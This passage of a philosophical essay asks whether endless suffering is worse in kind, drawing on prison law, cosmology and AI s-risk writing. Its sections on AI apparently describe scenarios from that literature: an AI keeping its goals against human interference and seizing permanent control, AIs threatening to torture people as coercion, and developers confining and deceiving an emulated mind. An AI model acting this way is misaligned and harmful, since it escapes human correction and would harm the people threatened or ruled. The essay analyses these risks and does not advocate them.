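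This is the best support from a real institution for the idea that having no prospect of an end is a harm separate from how long the suffering lasts. One of the court's reasons resembles Adams's concern with meaning. The court argued that without a review, a prisoner can never atone for his offence, because nothing he does can change his punishment. In a separate opinion, Judge Ann Power-Forde described hope as an essential part of being human and said that even the worst offenders keep it.

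But a whole life order is finite, since it ends when the prisoner dies. If it wrongs prisoners by leaving them without hope of release, finite suffering can involve this harm in full. The court was also deciding how a state may treat prisoners, not how bad their lives are. The judgment also left open how much hope the law requires. In *Hutchinson v United Kingdom* (2017), the Grand Chamber accepted whole life orders after the English Court of Appeal had explained that the power of release was wider than the published policy suggested.

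From 2005 to 2012, courts in England and Wales could impose a different kind of open-ended sentence, *imprisonment for public protection* (IPP). An IPP prisoner serves a minimum term and then stays in prison until the Parole Board decides it is safe to release him. Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases but not for people already serving it, and some prisoners with minimum terms of less than two years have spent more than a decade in prison.

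Prisoners serving IPP sentences have harmed themselves at a higher rate than those serving life sentences. Not knowing when a sentence will end probably causes severe distress, but it can't by itself explain this difference, because most life prisoners have no fixed release date either. IPP prisoners may suffer more because they expected to leave after a short minimum term, because the Parole Board has turned them down repeatedly, or because they are still serving a sentence that Parliament has abolished as unjust.

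The comparison has other weaknesses. People who received IPP sentences may have been more likely to have mental health problems already. Self-harm may also delay release, if it makes prisoners seem less stable or keeps them from completing the courses that the Parole Board wants to see. The prisoners who remain would then increasingly be those who were most distressed from the start. Self-harm rates usually count incidents rather than people, so a few prisoners who injure themselves often can raise the rate for a whole group.

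Even if we could correct for all this, the figures would concern a different condition from the one in *Vinter*. IPP prisoners have a prospect of release but no date, while the whole life prisoners had almost no prospect of release. Repeatedly disappointed hope may be harder to bear than certainty, so a prisoner who is sure his sentence will never end may not be the one who suffers most.

### Believing that suffering will never end

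Hopelessness, like the despair of the damned, depends on what the sufferer believes. Suppose two prisoners are held in equally harsh conditions. The authorities plan to free the first in five years but have told him that he will never leave. They will never free the second but have promised him a review, which they do not intend to hold. The first may despair while the second still hopes. If despair is what makes endless suffering worse, the first prisoner already suffers that harm, and the second avoids it for as long as he believes the promise.

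Despair of this kind makes suffering more intense each day. A person who knows that her torment is endless may suffer 12 units a year when she would otherwise suffer 10. This is a good reason to think that endless suffering is often worse, year for year, than suffering whose end is in sight. But it doesn't support the claim that endless suffering differs in kind, because the extra suffering can be measured like any other, and because falsely telling someone that her torment is endless could cause it just as well.

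*Vinter* suggests that having no prospect of release can make a person worse off, whatever he believes about his chances. On that view, the second prisoner is worse off than he thinks, because his hope is false. No measure of felt suffering would capture this harm, and the difference-in-kind claim needs a harm of this sort. But it would apply equally to someone who faces a trillion years of torment with no chance of shortening them, and to a prisoner who will die in his cell next year.

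No experiment could isolate the effect of endlessness itself. Researchers can change what people believe about the future, but they can only observe a finite stretch of anyone's suffering.

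## Whether suffering caused by AI could last without end

Whether suffering could last without end depends partly on physics. Every mind we know of uses energy and gives off heat, and a digital mind would do the same. To suffer without end, a mind would need either an unlimited supply of energy or a way to make a limited supply last forever.

### Living for ever on a finite store of energy

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, set out the hibernation plan that Ord uses as an example of a lesser infinity. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure rather than its material, so that life could move into colder and colder bodies as the universe cools. Under his scaling rule, a copy of a creature at half the temperature has the same experiences at half the speed and a quarter of the power, so each thought takes twice as long but uses half as much energy. If the creature keeps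 cooling, it can have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

The difficulty is waste heat. As a creature cools, the heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most heat it can radiate falls faster, with the cube, so below some temperature it would overheat if it stayed awake. Dyson's solution was for it to hibernate for a growing share of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept.

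In Dyson's main example, total experience grows with the fourth root of the age of the universe. The universe therefore has to be 10,000 times as old for there to be ten times as much experience, but the total has no limit. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

### The accelerating universe

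Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a *cosmological constant*, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life in such a universe must end.

Acceleration carries distant galaxies beyond a horizon, from which nothing can reach us. In about 150 billion years, light from outside our own supercluster of galaxies will arrive stretched more than 5,000-fold. After a little over two trillion years, its wavelength will exceed the width of the horizon. The matter, energy and information that any civilisation can collect is therefore finite. (Physicists usually put the information that fits within the horizon at about 10^122 bits.)

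A cosmological constant also sets a lowest temperature, because it fills space with faint radiation that never cools. Dyson's plan requires each thought to use less energy than the one before. Once a creature can't get any colder, every further thought uses at least some fixed amount of energy, so a finite store is enough for only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman think that Dyson's plan fails even without a cosmological constant. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and any clock made from finite matter eventually breaks, with nobody awake to mend it. A creature with finite memory must also erase old records to store new ones, and erasing gives off heat. They conclude that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations. They don't count the "eternal reshuffling of the same data" as living, so their conclusion about life doesn't cover it.

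This exception matters for suffering because an hour of agony is just as bad when it is repeated, even though a civilisation that hopes to learn and remember gains little from repetition. Some of their other arguments still apply to a repeating loop, however. The loop could avoid wasting energy only while it stayed in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, and they argue that this contact eventually ends. They also argue that random quantum events would eventually break the machinery.

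According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and later replied to Krauss and Starkman that his core argument still holds if analog computers replace digital ones.

The acceleration may not come from a cosmological constant. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney consider other kinds of dark energy, the general name for whatever drives the acceleration. If its density falls as the universe expands, the lowest possible temperature can fall too, in many cases fast enough for Dyson's schedule. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening, but they are not yet strong enough to count as a discovery. So the strongest physical argument against endless life depends on whether dark energy stays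 constant, which astronomers haven't settled.

Even if endless suffering is impossible, the physical limits allow suffering to last for an extremely long time. Krauss and Starkman estimate that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle survive for more than 10^50 years, which is more than 10^38 times as long as a trillion years, unless the decay of matter or some other problem ends life first.

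### Finite value and its exceptions

In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value unless current physics is wrong in some fundamental way. They assume a single universe, physical minds, and no way to exceed the speed of light or violate the laws of thermodynamics. Under these assumptions, the amount of matter humanity can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and cosmic expansion eventually stops that growth.

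In one illustration, they turn the entire mass of the Milky Way into human bodies, ignoring the need for air and food, and get 4 × 10^40 people. If each person suffered one unit a year for 10^50 years, the total would be 4 × 10^90 units. An endless itch would exceed that total, but if they are right, nobody will ever have one.

Sandberg and Manheim don't claim that infinite value has zero probability. In an online discussion titled *the upper limit of value*, a reader puts the chance that current physics is wrong in a way that allows infinities at more than 0.1 per cent. The reader thinks this is far too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, and concludes that expected value is infinite.

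But 0.1 per cent is only the chance that infinite value is possible. For an act today to cause endless suffering, someone must also discover the new physics, learn to use it, and use it to make a mind suffer, and the act must affect whether all this happens. If each of these four steps had a chance of one in a thousand, the overall chance would be one in 10^15. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million could ignore this one, but a fanatic could not.

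Tarsney and Wilkinson list several physical hypotheses on which our acts would affect infinitely many beings, none of them established. They consider *Boltzmann brains* the most plausible. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, empty space will keep producing rare random fluctuations forever, a few of which will form a brain or even a galaxy. What we do now may change which brains appear, but nobody can predict how, so the chance that a particular brain appears at a particular place is the same whichever option we choose. We can therefore leave these brains out of the comparison.

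The effects of our actions would be easier to predict if our descendants could create new universes or perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. Anything that made humanity more likely to survive would then make it more likely that infinitely many beings exist. *On infinite ethics* distinguishes this causal influence from *acausal* influence. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many near-copies of us, and some theories of rational choice treat our decisions as evidence about what those copies decide.

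Under most of these hypotheses, there would be infinitely many sufferers rather than one who suffers for ever. A typical Boltzmann brain would fall apart almost at once, and the inhabitants of a new universe might have ordinary lifespans. To suffer for ever, an inhabitant would have to keep moving to a new universe before the old one became uninhabitable. Freese and Kinney mention making a universe in a laboratory and moving into it, but only as speculation.

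Suffering could be endless in a different sense if infinitely many computations took place in a finite time. A suffering mind's first year of experience might take half a second of outside time, its second year a quarter of a second, its third an eighth, and so on. The mind would then experience infinitely many years within one second of outside time. If what matters is how long suffering lasts for the sufferer, this suffering is endless. But faster computation steps need more energy, so the energy required would grow without limit, and no known process could supply it.

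### Faster minds

A computer could run a digital mind at an enormous but finite speed, such as a million times human speed. After a trillion calendar years, that mind would have lived 10^18 subjective years, which is still finite.

Speed makes rescue much harder. If this mind were in torment and someone discovered the problem after a single day, the mind would already have experienced about 2,700 years of suffering. Even a minute's delay would add almost two years. A torment longer than recorded history could begin and end over a weekend, before any human institution noticed it.

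Fast minds also raise a problem for pure time discounting, because anyone who discounts must choose between calendar time and the time a mind experiences. At a discount rate of 1 per cent per calendar year, a million years of torment at ordinary speed counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted years. If a fast mind experienced a million years of torment within one calendar year, it would count for about 995,000. It is hard to believe that the second torment is nearly ten thousand times as bad, since both sufferers go through exactly the same thing.

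Under Dyson's scaling rule, a mind that runs at twice the temperature thinks twice as fast but uses twice as much energy on each thought, so a given store of energy gives it half as much experience. The longest possible torment would therefore occur in a mind that runs at a low temperature and thinks slowly. Better hardware could make a mind faster without heating it up, but it would not remove the limits that Krauss and Starkman describe.

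### Minds that repeat themselves

A machine with finite memory that follows fixed rules and receives no outside input must eventually repeat itself. With ten bits of memory, for example, it has 1,024 possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 1,025 steps, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. A human brain or an AI system has vastly more states, but if the number is finite, the same reasoning applies. Chance events or outside input can change the order of its experiences, but the number of possible experiences stays finite.

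A mind that repeats exactly can't know how many cycles it has completed, since a record of the number would make its state different each time. Counting years takes little memory (40 bits are enough for a trillion years, and 167 for 10^50 years), but an endless count eventually fills any finite memory. Dyson hoped to avoid this limit by storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, people could record the angle to more and more digits, so this memory's capacity would grow with the logarithm of time. Freese and Kinney reply that in an accelerating universe a finite system can store only finitely many memories. They conclude that no individual can live for ever, even if life in general can continue.

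For a sufferer with finite memory, the quintillionth cycle of suffering would feel no different from the first, even if the sufferer believed from the first day that the torment would never end. This counts against the idea that endless suffering is a different kind of experience. Beyond a certain length, extra time could add more of the same suffering but couldn't make it feel any longer.

Some people might deny that exact repetition adds anything. If only *different* experiences count, a torment that repeats forever is no worse than one cycle of it, and the same-intensity claim fails for any torment longer than one cycle. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom asked a similar question, whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one, and argued for two. One of his reasons is that a large enough universe already contains every possible human experience.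 If duplicates added nothing, hurting someone in such a universe would not increase the amount of pain.

That universe isn't far-fetched. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that, under an influential but disputed cosmological theory, the universe contains infinitely many near-perfect duplicates of everything around us.

Bostrom's case concerns two brains, but repetition within one life seems even easier to count. Suppose a hospital puts a patient through a painful procedure every day and resets her brain to the same state every night. Tuesday's procedure hurts as much as Monday's, and a nurse who could cancel Wednesday's would have as good a reason to do so as to cancel Monday's. If repeated pain counts in full, an endless loop of pain adds up to an infinite amount after all, provided physics allows such a loop.

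### Whether digital minds can suffer

Dyson considered it an open question whether consciousness depends on matter or structure, and thought that experimental biology might answer it fairly soon. Nearly half a century later, it is still open. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. If so, running the right program on a computer won't produce it. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues look for features in the design of AI systems that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Their method can raise or lower the estimated likelihood that a system is conscious, but it can't settle whether it is.

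AI systems' statements about themselves are weak evidence of whether they suffer. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that chatbots can imitate the behaviour of conscious beings because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A chatbot that says it is in pain may be repeating what people say when they are in pain.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models correctly detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that they have some unreliable access to their own internal states, but it doesn't show that they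 feel anything. Anthropic said in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it was very uncertain whether they have moral status.

Suffering requires more than consciousness, since a conscious system might have no unpleasant experiences. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes the requirements for suffering as a major unknown. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering could easily create enormous numbers of sufferers by accident. But if suffering needs a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, such accidents would be rarer.

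Nobody has shown that any AI system suffers, or that none could. The scenarios below differ in how much they depend on whether AI systems can suffer, because some of the possible victims are human.

### Permanent control

Human tyrannies have ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides or rivals won. Advanced AI might rule out some of these endings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that an AI with long-term goals will usually try to keep them, since it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. An AI can also copy itself. The first AI able to defeat its competitors and protect its goals from human interference could put the world into a state that lasts for a very long time, perhaps forever.

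People could use this power cruelly. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that people who enjoy causing suffering may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. Many other people think serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine a future society that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, and cite Roman gladiator fights as evidence that societies can consider cruelty respectable.

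A mistake might also make an AI cruel. If its designers almost succeeded in teaching it to care about suffering, it would treat suffering as important, and a small error could then make it cause suffering instead of preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a harmless precedent. OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug reversed the goal, and the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could.

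The scenario of an AI-enforced regime that outlasts every human one goes beyond the evidence from the personality research, the gladiators and the OpenAI bug. It also assumes that the AI is powerful enough to rule, that its goals stay fixed, that no rival can overthrow it, and that it wants or tolerates suffering.

"Permanent" is also weaker than "endless". Like a torment with a yearly chance of release, a regime is certain to end unless its yearly chance of collapse keeps shrinking quickly towards zero. Backup copies and automatic repairs could make collapse much less likely, but Krauss and Starkman's point that an alarm clock eventually breaks is a problem for any system made from a finite amount of matter.

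### Threats and conflict

An AI that doesn't care about suffering might still create it to pressure an AI that does. Suppose the first wants some territory, and the second would rather give it up than let a million people be tortured. If the threat is credible, the second AI gives way and nobody suffers. But the second AI may have adopted a policy of never giving in, while the first has bound itself to carry out its threats. If each misjudges the other, the torture goes ahead and both are worse off than if they had reached a deal.

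Both sides therefore have a reason to avoid this outcome, as the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges. People have the same reason to avoid wars, but history shows that they still fight them and take hostages. No one knows whether future AI systems will make threats of this kind or find better ways to bargain.

The victims would suffer for a long time only if the threatener chose to threaten long suffering, and that choice depends partly on what the other side fears. An AI that accepted the any-probability claim would give up almost anything to avoid a barely credible threat of endless torment, so its opponents would have a strong reason to make one. Sotala and Gloor warn of a similar problem with a proposed safety measure, which is to give an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering. Other AIs could coerce such an AI by creating suffering. Carrying out a threat uses resources, so a threatener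 whose threat has failed has some reason to stop, unless it wants its future threats to be believed.

### Suffering as a by-product

Animals probably evolved pain because it guides behaviour effectively. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI indifferent to suffering might build worker programs that feel pain for the same reason. These workers might have few pleasures to make up for the pain. On one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI whose workers had fixed tasks might therefore have a use only for negative emotions. It might also create suffering minds in detailed simulations, for instance to study human psychology or to replay the evolution of life.

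Animal farming is the closest real comparison. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that the number of land animals killed each year for meat rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Most farmers don't want animals to suffer, but suffering is a side effect of producing meat cheaply. Sotala and Gloor also present the more hopeful view that people are generally lazy rather than evil. If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, people will switch even if they don't care about animals, and the suffering will end. Nobody knows whether digital workers that don't suffer would be cheaper than ones that do.

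The comparison with farming supports the idea of suffering on a huge scale, but gives little reason to expect any individual to suffer for long. Farmers kill most animals young because keeping them alive costs money. An AI that simulated people to study them might likewise delete them when it finished. It would be terrible if a trillion minds each suffered for a day, but no individual would suffer for long. An AI might keep one worker running for ages if replacing it were difficult, but copying a program is usually easy.

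### Life extension without an exit

Death limits how long anyone can suffer today, and some people would choose it. In a study that Sotala and Gloor cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered it worse than death to be incontinent, rely on a feeding tube or be unable to get out of bed. Several countries allow people in some such conditions to end their lives. AI might help researchers slow or reverse ageing, which would greatly benefit anyone who remained free to refuse it. But someone whose captors controlled the treatment would no longer be able to escape suffering by dying.

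Even without a captor, an AI given a badly chosen goal could prolong suffering. One that had learned to prevent every death might keep people alive who were suffering and wanted to die. Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, call this kind of failure *flawed realization*, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but makes a mistake that ruins the result. As a historical case of misplaced values, they mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain.

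Human beings can certainly suffer, but medicine may never be able to keep one alive without end. No one has yet lived to 130, and keeping a brain alive and conscious for a million years would mean repairing or replacing all of it many times over. A digital copy of a human brain would be easier to preserve, and deleting it might not free it, because anyone with a backup could restart it. But nobody has made such a copy, and whether one would feel anything depends on the question that Dyson left open.

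## How much weight prolonged AI-caused suffering should get

Even if physics rules out endless suffering, people who worry about AI must still decide how much effort to put into preventing finite but enormous suffering. Writers on s-risks discuss this question, and they define s-risks by the amount of suffering involved. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a 2016 definition by Althaus and Gloor, in which s-risks involve suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The center takes this to mean amounts that are significant on the scale of the whole long-term future.

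By this definition, enough digital minds suffering for a single day each would count, while one person tortured for ten thousand years would not.

### The case for priority

The Center on Long-Term Risk finds three premises behind most arguments for making s-risks a priority:

1. We should focus on the long-term future, because most beings who matter morally may live then and we can predictably improve their prospects.
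2. Reducing intense suffering should be among our main aims for that future.
3. The most effective way to reduce it is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes.

The third premise depends on how unevenly suffering is spread across possible futures. Suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering, but one future in a hundred contains 1,000. The bad future then accounts for about 91 per cent of the expected suffering. Halving its chance would prevent five times as much expected suffering as removing all the suffering from every typical future. The argument works with finite numbers, so it doesn't depend on the any-intensity claim or the any-probability claim.

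Althaus and Gloor also gave practical reasons. Few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. Preventing a vast increase in suffering may also be easier than bringing about a very good future, which requires many things to go right together. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, applies this to the design of AI. The amount of suffering could vary enormously even among futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity, so he recommends "fail-safe" measures, which are meant to avoid the worst futures rather than bring about one ideal future.

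Most of this work concerns AI that escapes control or ends up with the wrong goals. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that AI could also be dangerous if it faithfully adopts our present values. Our societies tolerate factory farming and much other severe suffering, which an AI aligned with those values could preserve and expand. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* supports this worry with history. Past societies failed to recognize their own atrocities, so it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago.

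Leighton and Veldran recommend that policymakers and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. Keeping AI under human control seems to conflict with preventing suffering if human values are the problem, because people would then direct AI according to those flawed values. The best answer is probably that people can change their minds, as they did about slavery, whereas an uncontrolled AI might make its values permanent.

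Their list of risks is also broad, from unemployment and addictive products to AI that inflicts suffering as a deterrent. It even includes the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life, which would end suffering. Anyone who objects to this must value something besides the absence of suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes ranking such problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how much attention they already get. It adds that suffering is deeply important under virtually every plausible moral theory. That is true, but these theories can still differ on what to give up to prevent it.

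### An invented choice

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a safety measure would cut the chance of a cruel AI-enforced regime from two in a million to one in a million, but raise the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand.

Under the regime, the same ten billion people would live in agony for a billion years, each suffering 1,000 units a year. If neither the regime nor extinction happened, ten billion people at a time would live good lives for a million years, each gaining 10 units a year. Extinction counts as zero. The regime is then worth −10^22 units and the good future +10^17.

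The measure shifts a one-in-a-million probability from the regime to the good future, but it also shifts a one-in-a-thousand probability from the good future to extinction.

| View | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Advice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endless torment, no discounting** | Infinite | 10^14 | Adopt, because an infinite harm outweighs any finite loss |
| **Finite torment, no discounting** | 10^16 | 10^14 | Adopt, because the torment is long enough to outweigh its small chance |
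| **1% yearly discounting** | 10^9 | 10^10 | Reject, because later centuries of torment add almost nothing |
| **Cap of 1 million units per life** | 10^11 | 10^14 | Reject, because only the first thousand years of agony count |
| **Ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000** | 0 | 10^14 | Reject, because the regime is too unlikely to count |
| **Lexical priority for agony** | Less agony | Only breaks ties | Adopt, because no loss of happiness can outweigh agony |

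The first row differs from the second only in assuming that the torment never ends, and the advice is the same. The advice would differ if the measure lowered the chance of the regime by only one in a billion. The finite benefit would then fall to 10^13, which is too small to justify the measure on the second view. With endless torment, the benefit would still be infinite.

Without discounting, the advice also depends on how long the torment would last compared with the good future that extinction would prevent. If that future too lasted a billion years, the loss from extinction would be a thousand times as large, and the second view would imply rejecting the measure. If the good future and the torment were both endless, a hyperreal calculation would come out against the measure by about ten to one.

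The advice also depends on the limits in the other rows. A cap above roughly ten billion units per life, or ten million years of agony, would reverse it. So would a probability threshold of one in a million, because both chances of the regime are at least that high.

Lexical priority has another implication that many people will find repugnant. Even a good future would probably contain some agony from disease, accidents and crime, so if reducing agony were the only consideration that could not be outweighed, the measure's extra extinction risk might count in its *favour*. But Knutsson and Vinding point out that suffering-focused views can include other principles, such as respect for individual autonomy. Someone with such a view can give agony great weight and still refuse to impose death on people who want to live.

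### Guessing the chances and the effects

Nobody can measure whether the chance of such a regime is, say, two in a million. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an essay that urges campaigners to emphasise suffering, grants that such an outcome is less likely than extinction. A critic commenting on the essay replies that s-risks are even more speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would make people more likely to dismiss them as religious prophecy in scientific language. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction.

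A common answer is that suffering could come about in many ways, including cruelty, threats, badly chosen goals and indifference. Most of these routes require AI powerful enough to secure lasting control, and many also require digital minds that can suffer. If either assumption is false, every route that depends on it is ruled out. So a hundred routes with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each can't be assumed to have a combined chance of about 1 per cent, as they would if they were independent.

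A guess can still be good enough for a decision. In the invented choice, on the undiscounted finite view, the measure is better if it lowers the chance of the regime by more than about one in a hundred million. A decision-maker therefore needs some reason to think the reduction is closer to one in a million than to one in a billion, but with no past cases to count, they may not have one.

We may also not know which actions reduce the risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* warns that progress in alignment could increase misuse, or produce AI that carries out its instructions perversely. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* suggests that aligning only one AI could do more harm than good, because other AIs could torture humans to blackmail it. If so, a measure meant to halve the risk could double it.

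The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that we can aim at *persistent states*, conditions that the world, once in them, is unlikely to leave for a very long time. Suppose we could tell which of two possible AI-run orders was more likely to produce vast suffering, and could make the other more likely within the next few decades. We would then need to predict the effects of our acts over those decades rather than over a million years. We would still have to judge which order is worse, which the center accepts may be very hard.

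Another option is to put future generations in a better position to act, since they will know more. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly favours research and building up the field, which may be useful however AI develops. Both are sensible under deep uncertainty, but an argument from vast stakes was supposed to justify more than further research.

### What extinction would lose

The invented measure adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten billion people, which amounts to ten million deaths in expectation. It would also spare an expected 10,000 people a billion years of agony each. How these compare depends partly on whether extinction is also a loss because future people would never be born.

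Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and suffering, count that loss in full. Others accept the *Asymmetry*, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for the people who die. If each of them loses forty good years, worth 400 units, the expected loss from the extra extinction risk falls from 10^14 units to 4 × 10^9. The measure then looks far better, but the reason has nothing to do with whether suffering is endless.

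Sotala and Gloor compare the fate of a civilisation with that of a person. Many people think some fates are worse than death, so a future in which civilisation survives in enormous suffering may be worse than extinction. The comparison makes this plausible, but it doesn't make it plausible that halving a tiny chance of such a future justifies a much larger increase in the chance of extinction.

Someone unsure which moral theory is right might still favour reducing s-risks, because most theories count severe suffering as bad but differ on which good things to promote. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this argument, but the argument supports only measures that do little harm by other moral standards. A measure that raises the risk of extinction is very bad according to every theory that gives great weight to humanity's future.

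### Weak complaints from many people

In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Curran raises an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves fifty lives in expectation, but each citizen can complain only of a five-in-ten-million increase in risk, while each patient can complain of near-certain death.

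Someone who compares complaints one by one will help the patients. Curran argues that limited aggregation has the same result, because the citizens' complaints are too weak to be relevant. She supports this with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Crossing carries a tiny risk of death, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. If a person may not use such a risk as a reason to let someone die, she argues, many people's small risks shouldn't add up to a reason either.

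One might instead consider the complaints of whoever actually dies. If each citizen faced a separate risk, about fifty more people would die without the research, and their complaints would be as strong as the patients'. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. If Arthur funds the research, there is a 99.99995 per cent chance that he will save nobody, so he can't tell the patients that he expects to save fifty others instead. Curran includes s-risks among these all-or-nothing risks.

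But her examples compare one death with another, and prolonged torment is a much greater harm than death. If crossing the road gave Harry a one-in-two-million chance of a billion years of torture, or 500 years in expectation, it would no longer be obvious that he must cross. If the strength of a complaint is the harm multiplied by its chance, as Curran's method implies, each person's complaint against near-permanent torment can be very strong even when the chance is tiny.

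In the invented choice, every living person faces both risks. For each of them, the measure removes a thousand years of expected agony and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Comparing their complaints therefore favours the measure, unless the badness of a life has a low enough cap. People whom extinction would prevent from existing are harder to place, because they may have no complaint at all. (Curran sets that problem aside.)

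Her objection is much stronger against risks that involve vast numbers of short-lived victims. If a trillion digital minds each faced a one-in-a-million chance of suffering for one day, each would have a very weak complaint. Suffering that arises as a by-product of AI work may well take this form. Complaint-based views thus give a reason to care about how long each victim's torment lasts, which the definition of an s-risk leaves out.

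Curran finds it hard to give up the judgment that we must save a man on a railway track, however many passengers will be late as a result. But she also thinks a plausible theory should permit us to work on catastrophic risks and s-risks, and she suspects that no theory can consistently permit this work and preserve the judgment about the railway.

### Harm happening now

People can also use concern about extreme cases to excuse neglecting present ones. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that AI ethics has shifted its attention away from documented harms to people and towards the speculative moral claims of future machines. A company might publicise its concern for digital minds while its systems discriminate against job applicants. The paper doesn't argue that philosophers should abandon questions about artificial minds, but it does argue that extending moral concern to them cannot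 correct the imbalance.

The two concerns sometimes support the same measures. Leighton and Veldran's list includes workplace surveillance and factory farming, and laws against repressive uses of AI could protect people now and make a cruel regime less likely later. But money and political attention are limited, which creates a practical problem for fanaticism. If every hour spent on an extreme risk counts as trillions of units of expected benefit, helping an ordinary victim can never be a better use of that hour.

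A decision-maker could avoid this by reserving some resources for documented harms, however expected-value calculations would allocate the rest. Such a rule is hard to derive from a theory that simply adds up value. It is compatible with Cowen and Parfit's distinction between what would be best and what morality demands, and with theories that recognise special duties to people we are already harming.

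### Irreversibility and the lack of an exit

Even if nothing is literally endless, some suffering might be *irreversible*, meaning that nobody could stop it once it had begun. The sufferer might also have *no exit*, meaning that they couldn't choose to leave or end the suffering. A hundred years of torment could have both properties.

Early mistakes do more harm when they can't be reversed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a new kind of computation is agony for the mind undergoing it, and researchers would discover this after a year. If they can then switch it off, the expected harm is 0.01 years of agony. If the machinery will run for a thousand years whatever anyone does, the expected harm is ten years. Being able to stop the computation removes 99.9 per cent of the expected harm, and researchers don't have to settle beforehand whether the mind is conscious.

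This calculation gives irreversible suffering more weight only because the expected amount of suffering is greater. It also depends on people noticing the agony and wanting to stop it. Fast minds are a special problem because they could suffer a great deal before anyone noticed.

Extinction is irreversible too, so we can't use irreversibility alone to decide whether prolonged suffering is worse. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for preserving humanity's *option value*, because people who survive can reconsider their values and correct mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that permanent control by a hostile AI would also destroy this option, since people would be alive but unable to act on anything they learned. That is a good reply to the claim that survival always keeps our options open, but most ways of surviving don't involve such control.

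Having no way out distinguishes the two cases better, because extinction leaves nobody trapped. It also makes existing harms worse. As *Vinter* suggested, a prisoner with no prospect of release may suffer a wrong in addition to the years in prison. If Adams is right about defeat, rescue can also matter because someone who survives torment may later find meaning in it. Switching off the mind would stop the pain but leave no later life in which to find that meaning. So being able to release a sufferer into a better life is worth more than being able to delete them, although deletion may be better than continued agony.

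An overseer's power to stop a process also differs from a sufferer's power to leave, and the overseer may be causing the suffering. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate the problem with Emma, an imagined digital emulation of a human brain. Her developers confine her, induce fear when she has unwanted thoughts, erase her memories and trick her into believing that she has escaped. They could stop at any time, but she has no way to leave. One stage of this lasts about ten million subjective years but just under two calendar years.

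Bradley and Saad don't predict that real systems will go through all this, and note that many might not exist long enough. They use Emma's case to show how ordinary safety methods, such as confinement and deceptive tests, could wrong a mind that merits moral consideration. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds and then aligning them, and that developers should solve the ethical problems first. Metzinger has proposed a stricter rule, a ban on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

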